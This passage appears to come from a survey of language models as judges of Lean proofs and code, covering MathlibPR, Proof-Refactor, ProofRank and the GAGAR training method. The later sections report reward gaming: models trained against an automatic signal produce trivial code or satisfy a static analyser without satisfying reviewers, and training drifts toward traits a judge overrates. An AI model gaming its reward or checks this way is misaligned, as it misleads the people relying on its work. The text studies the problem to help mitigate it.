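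2. It also gets automatic warnings about matters such as style and imports.
3. It also gets the contributor's title and description.

Four models without tools judged the whole collection. Two agents, which could also search the library as it stood at the time, judged 500 accepted versions and 500 others. These are the results at stage 3:

| | Accepted versions recognised | Other versions recognised | Balanced accuracy | Valid answers |
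|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 99.9% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 97.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 11.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, so a program that approved everything would score 50%. Codex scored barely higher. Scores can fall well below 50% because "uncertain" and invalid answers count as errors. Many of Claude Code's answers were invalid because it ran past a five-minute limit, while Codex was allowed fifteen. Goedel and Kimina, which were trained to write Lean proofs, mostly returned essays or Lean code instead of filling in the required form, so their low scores are not evidence about their judgment.

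The agents' definite verdicts are more informative. Codex approved 875 versions, of which mathlib had accepted 460 (53%). Codex rejected 83, and 60 of those rejections (72%) were correct. Claude Code's rejections were correct about as often. A rejection from either agent is a useful warning, but each agent failed to reject 88% of the versions that mathlib had not accepted.

The scores contain some information that the verdicts lose. Given one accepted version and one other version at random, Codex scored the accepted one higher about 61% of the time, and Claude Code did so 66% of the time, counting only its valid answers. A stricter cut-off would probably have caught more unready versions. Both agents ranked the versions best at stage 1, so the extra evidence did not help them.

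These figures probably understate what current agents can do. Both models date from early 2026, and Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off.

### Two versions of the same contribution

Pull requests differ in subject and difficulty, which could hide a model's ability to recognise quality. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared each model's scores for an early version and the accepted version of the same contribution. A pair counts as correct if the accepted version scores higher, and as half correct if the scores are equal.

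At stage 3, DeepSeek got 51.1% and Qwen 49.1%, about what guessing would give. The other two models gave too few valid answers to compare. The agents did not take this test because their samples contained fewer than 15 such pairs, so nobody knows how well an agent would do.

At stage 1, DeepSeek judged 38.0% of 3,563 pairs correctly, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It must have counted some regular difference between the versions against the accepted one. The benchmark takes the accepted changes from mathlib's main branch and the earlier ones from the contributor's branch, so the difference may have nothing to do with quality.

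A version may also count as unready for a trivial reason, for example because a reviewer asked for one new name or a missing comment, or because the author made a change before anyone had reviewed the code. A model that calls such a version ready is not badly wrong. Xie and colleagues checked 30 of the pull requests that mathlib never accepted and found a documented technical concern in 20. In 15 of these, the concern applied to the version in the benchmark and the model had the evidence to see it. Leaving out all the never-accepted pull requests hardly changed the results. But Xie and colleagues did not do this check on the versions that contributors later revised, which make up 82% of the unready ones.

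No experts have taken the test under the same conditions, so we don't know what a good score would be. It would probably be well below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

A model can also correctly reject something for the wrong reason. Xie and colleagues compared the models' explanations for 12 correct rejections with what the reviewers had written. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of it in all three of its cases. The six explanations from DeepSeek and Goedel did not match the reviewers' concerns at all.

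Codex was uncertain in only 41 cases, but the concerns in its output were mostly about the matters that mathlib's review guide treats as easiest. The output mentioned documentation in 76% of these cases and naming in 59%, but never mentioned fit with the library's interfaces.

### A rubric for refactored proofs

A more detailed rubric might help a model look beyond names and comments. The one that Fu and colleagues used for Proof-Refactor divides each of its five dimensions into three scores from 1 to 5:

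| Dimension | What the model scores |
|---|---|
| Structure | A short main proof, complexity spread over meaningful helpers, clear dependencies |
| Signature quality | Natural statements, few inputs and conditions, suitable generality |
| Tactic quality | Understandable steps, use of named lemmas, broad automation only for routine goals |
| Reuse | Helpers that do real work, could be useful elsewhere and are all used |
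| Human readability | A clear argument, mathlib's style, easy repairs |

The rubric gives no credit for the number of lemmas or for shortness alone. It penalises what it calls "fake modularity", including wrappers, which only rename something, and dead helpers, which nothing uses. This invented file has one of each:

```lean
-- a wrapper: it only renames Nat.lt_trans
theorem lt_chain {a b c : Nat} (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a < c :=
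  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2

-- a dead helper: no proof uses it
theorem lt_next (n : Nat) : n < n + 1 := Nat.lt_add_one n

example (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a < b) (h2 : b < c) : a ≤ c :=
  Nat.le_of_lt (lt_chain h1 h2)
```

Calling `Nat.lt_trans` directly and deleting both lemmas would be better, though the rubric accepts a single-use helper if it exposes real structure.

The penalties are weaker than they look, because the overall score is the average of all 15 scores. If a file with unused helpers gets 1 instead of 5 on that item and loses nothing elsewhere, its overall score falls by 4/15, or 0.27 points. A program can find unused helpers exactly, so it would be safer to have one reject the file until someone removes them.

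The human review that matched the model's judgments three-quarters of the time covered only 28 problems. That works out to 21 matches, and the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 57% to 87%.

Random guessing would give 50% agreement, but that may be too low a baseline. If the people and the model each chose Proof-Refactor's version 80% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they would still agree on 68% of the problems (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Fu and colleagues do not report how often the people preferred each system or how often two people agreed. Because the people and the model used the same rubric, the test shows at most that the model applies it roughly as people do.

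### Comparing proofs in ordinary language

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) validated their judge in more detail. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 competition problems and proofs written in ordinary language. It compares models on five measures: conciseness, computational ease (how well a proof avoids heavy calculation), cognitive simplicity (how easy the argument is to follow), the variety of a model's methods, and its ability to use a method on request.

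To measure conciseness, a language model shortens each proof p as much as it can without changing the argument. If p̃ is the shortened version and |p| is the number of words in p, the proof's compressibility is

C(p) = |p|/|p̃|

A proof that shrinks from 300 words to 200 has a compressibility of 1.5, and one that shrinks from 600 to 500 has a compressibility of 1.2. The second proof counts as more concise, although it is twice as long, because a smaller share of it is padding. Differences of up to 10% count as ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs had an average compressibility of 3.51, compared with 1.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

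For computational ease and cognitive simplicity, a model called GPT-OSS-120B sees two proofs of the same problem and chooses between them. This avoids having to decide how much calculation is too much, which depends on the problem. Petrov and colleagues compared these methods, and cheaper ones, with the choices of human annotators:

| Agreement with human annotators | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
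|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 58.2% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| ProofRank's method | 59.9% | 82.1% | 85.3% |
| Cheaper method | 42.3% | 66.7% | 66.1% |

For conciseness, the simpler method was to count words, which agreed with people less than half the time. For the other two measures, it was to score each proof separately from 0 to 10. Choosing between two proofs worked much better than either. Fu and colleagues' judge combines scoring with comparison, since it gives each refactoring a score but sees both together.

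Three of the paper's authors made nearly all the human choices. An outside annotator agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, though on only 22 pairs per measure. The authors could not agree on which proof was more concise, because different proofs were wordy in different places.

ProofRank compares two proofs only if both reach the right answer and justify it fully. When Petrov and colleagues removed this filter, the five most accurate models did worse than before in 18 of 20 comparisons, because weaker models' wrong proofs often looked short and simple. In Lean, the kernel does this filtering by rejecting invalid proofs.

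Across 13 models, accuracy correlated only weakly with most measures of quality (rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.4), but strongly with the ability to use a requested method (0.89). With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The three most accurate models also took first place on four of the five measures.

A prompt can change a model's style, but sometimes it also makes the model less accurate. After a mild request for brevity, the typical model's proofs beat its usual ones on conciseness about 83% of the time, but accuracy fell by a median of 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request raised that rate to about 94% and the median loss to 10.9 points, with GPT-5.6 Sol losing 31.7 points. The models had started to leave out necessary steps. Requests for easier arguments or lighter calculation lowered accuracy by only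 about two points.

Because different readers need different proofs, Petrov and colleagues treat a high rating as better on only one measure, the ability to use a requested method. A proof heavy in calculation, for example, is tedious to read but less likely to skip a step. So anyone who wants to turn such measures into a reward must first decide who the reader is.

### What can sway a judge

Language models that act as judges are known to sometimes favour the first answer, the longer answer, or their own. ProofRank puts each pair of proofs in random order and estimates the remaining effect of position as part of its ratings. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the 13 models being judged, but its own proofs came eighth for computational ease and close to last for cognitive simplicity, so it showed no obvious favouritism.

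Leniency may be a bigger problem in code review. Codex approved 87.5% of the MathlibPR sample, only half of which mathlib had accepted. Comparing two versions avoids this problem because the model must pick one, but a reviewer often has only one version and needs to know whether it is good enough.

### Quality as a training reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls for rewards that distinguish better fixes from worse ones. It also suggests learning continuously from users' feedback, which developers now mostly collect from old logs.

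Using a judge as a reward is riskier than using it to compare finished work, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge overrates. Suppose one proof in 50 has a feature the judge overrates, such as long, confident comments. A validation sample of 28 proofs would have a 57% chance of including no proof with that feature. But training would reward the feature every time it appeared, so it could end up in most of the model's proofs.

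Kadam's review of 628 studies found this kind of gaming wherever a single automatic signal was used to measure quality. Some fixes passed a static analyser but did not satisfy reviewers, and some models trained with reinforcement learning produced trivial code. Kadam's own experiments found a milder version. When models revised their code in response to an analyser's warnings, the number of warnings fell, but a language-model judge rated the code lower for every model tested. For two models, generating more attempts and choosing the one with the best score, which was based largely on the analyser, also lowered correctness on hidden tests.

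GAGAR, a method from Xiaomi, reduces this risk by counting quality only for attempts that pass the tests (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*). In ordinary training of this kind, a passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failing one gets 0, and the model learns from the difference between each reward and the group's average. If three of six attempts pass, each pass gets +0.5 and each failure −0.5.

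GAGAR adds an agent that reads all the attempts together, runs checks where necessary and ranks the passing ones. Each pass then gets a weight. If the weights are 1, 0.85 and 0.2, the method multiplies them by 0.5 and scales the results up so that they still total 1.5:

| Attempt | Ordinary training | Weight | GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pass | +0.50 | 1 | +0.73 |
| Middling pass | +0.50 | 0.85 | +0.62 |
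| Worst pass | +0.50 | 0.2 | +0.15 |
| Each failure | −0.50 | – | −0.50 |

Even the worst passing attempt gets more credit than any failing attempt, so a model gains nothing by writing tidy code that doesn't work. All the attempts come from one model, so the grader can't favour its own work over another model's.

When Dong and colleagues lowered the credit for poor passes without giving it to the better ones, penalties outweighed rewards. The model's attempts then grew from 47,100 tokens to 114,100 over 30 training steps, compared with 69,900 when they redistributed the credit, and its results became unstable.

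After 28 steps, the model trained with GAGAR solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on tests alone. On 30 of these tasks, Claude Opus 5 graded both models' work without being told which model had produced it. Among passing attempts, those from the GAGAR-trained model had an average win rate of 69.8%.

Both comparisons make the method look better than it is. The model trained on tests alone had solved 58.5% at step 20 but had got worse by the time of the comparison, so a fairer gap in pass rate is about four or five points. The quality comparison used the same deteriorated version. Opus 5 also judged quality by the same five criteria that the grader had used in training, and Dong and colleagues had used Opus 5 as the grader in an early version of the system. No human reviewers took part. The results show that training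 can raise a quality score without lowering the pass rate, but not that maintainers would merge more of the code.

The criteria also encourage good abstraction in some ways and discourage it in others. They favour reusing existing functions and penalise redundant helpers, which would discourage some of the faults in the Grothendieck and sphere packing projects. But consistency with the codebase, which covers reuse, has only 10% of the weight in the grader's initial ranking. Making few changes has 20%, and that criterion counts "unrelated refactoring" against an attempt. An agent that noticed two near-copies of a function and merged them while fixing a bug could score lower than one that fixed the bug in both places. Many maintainers would agree with that preference for a single patch, but over a long series of patches it could leave the duplicates in place, as happened with `parse_literal`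 and its near-copy in SlopCodeBench.
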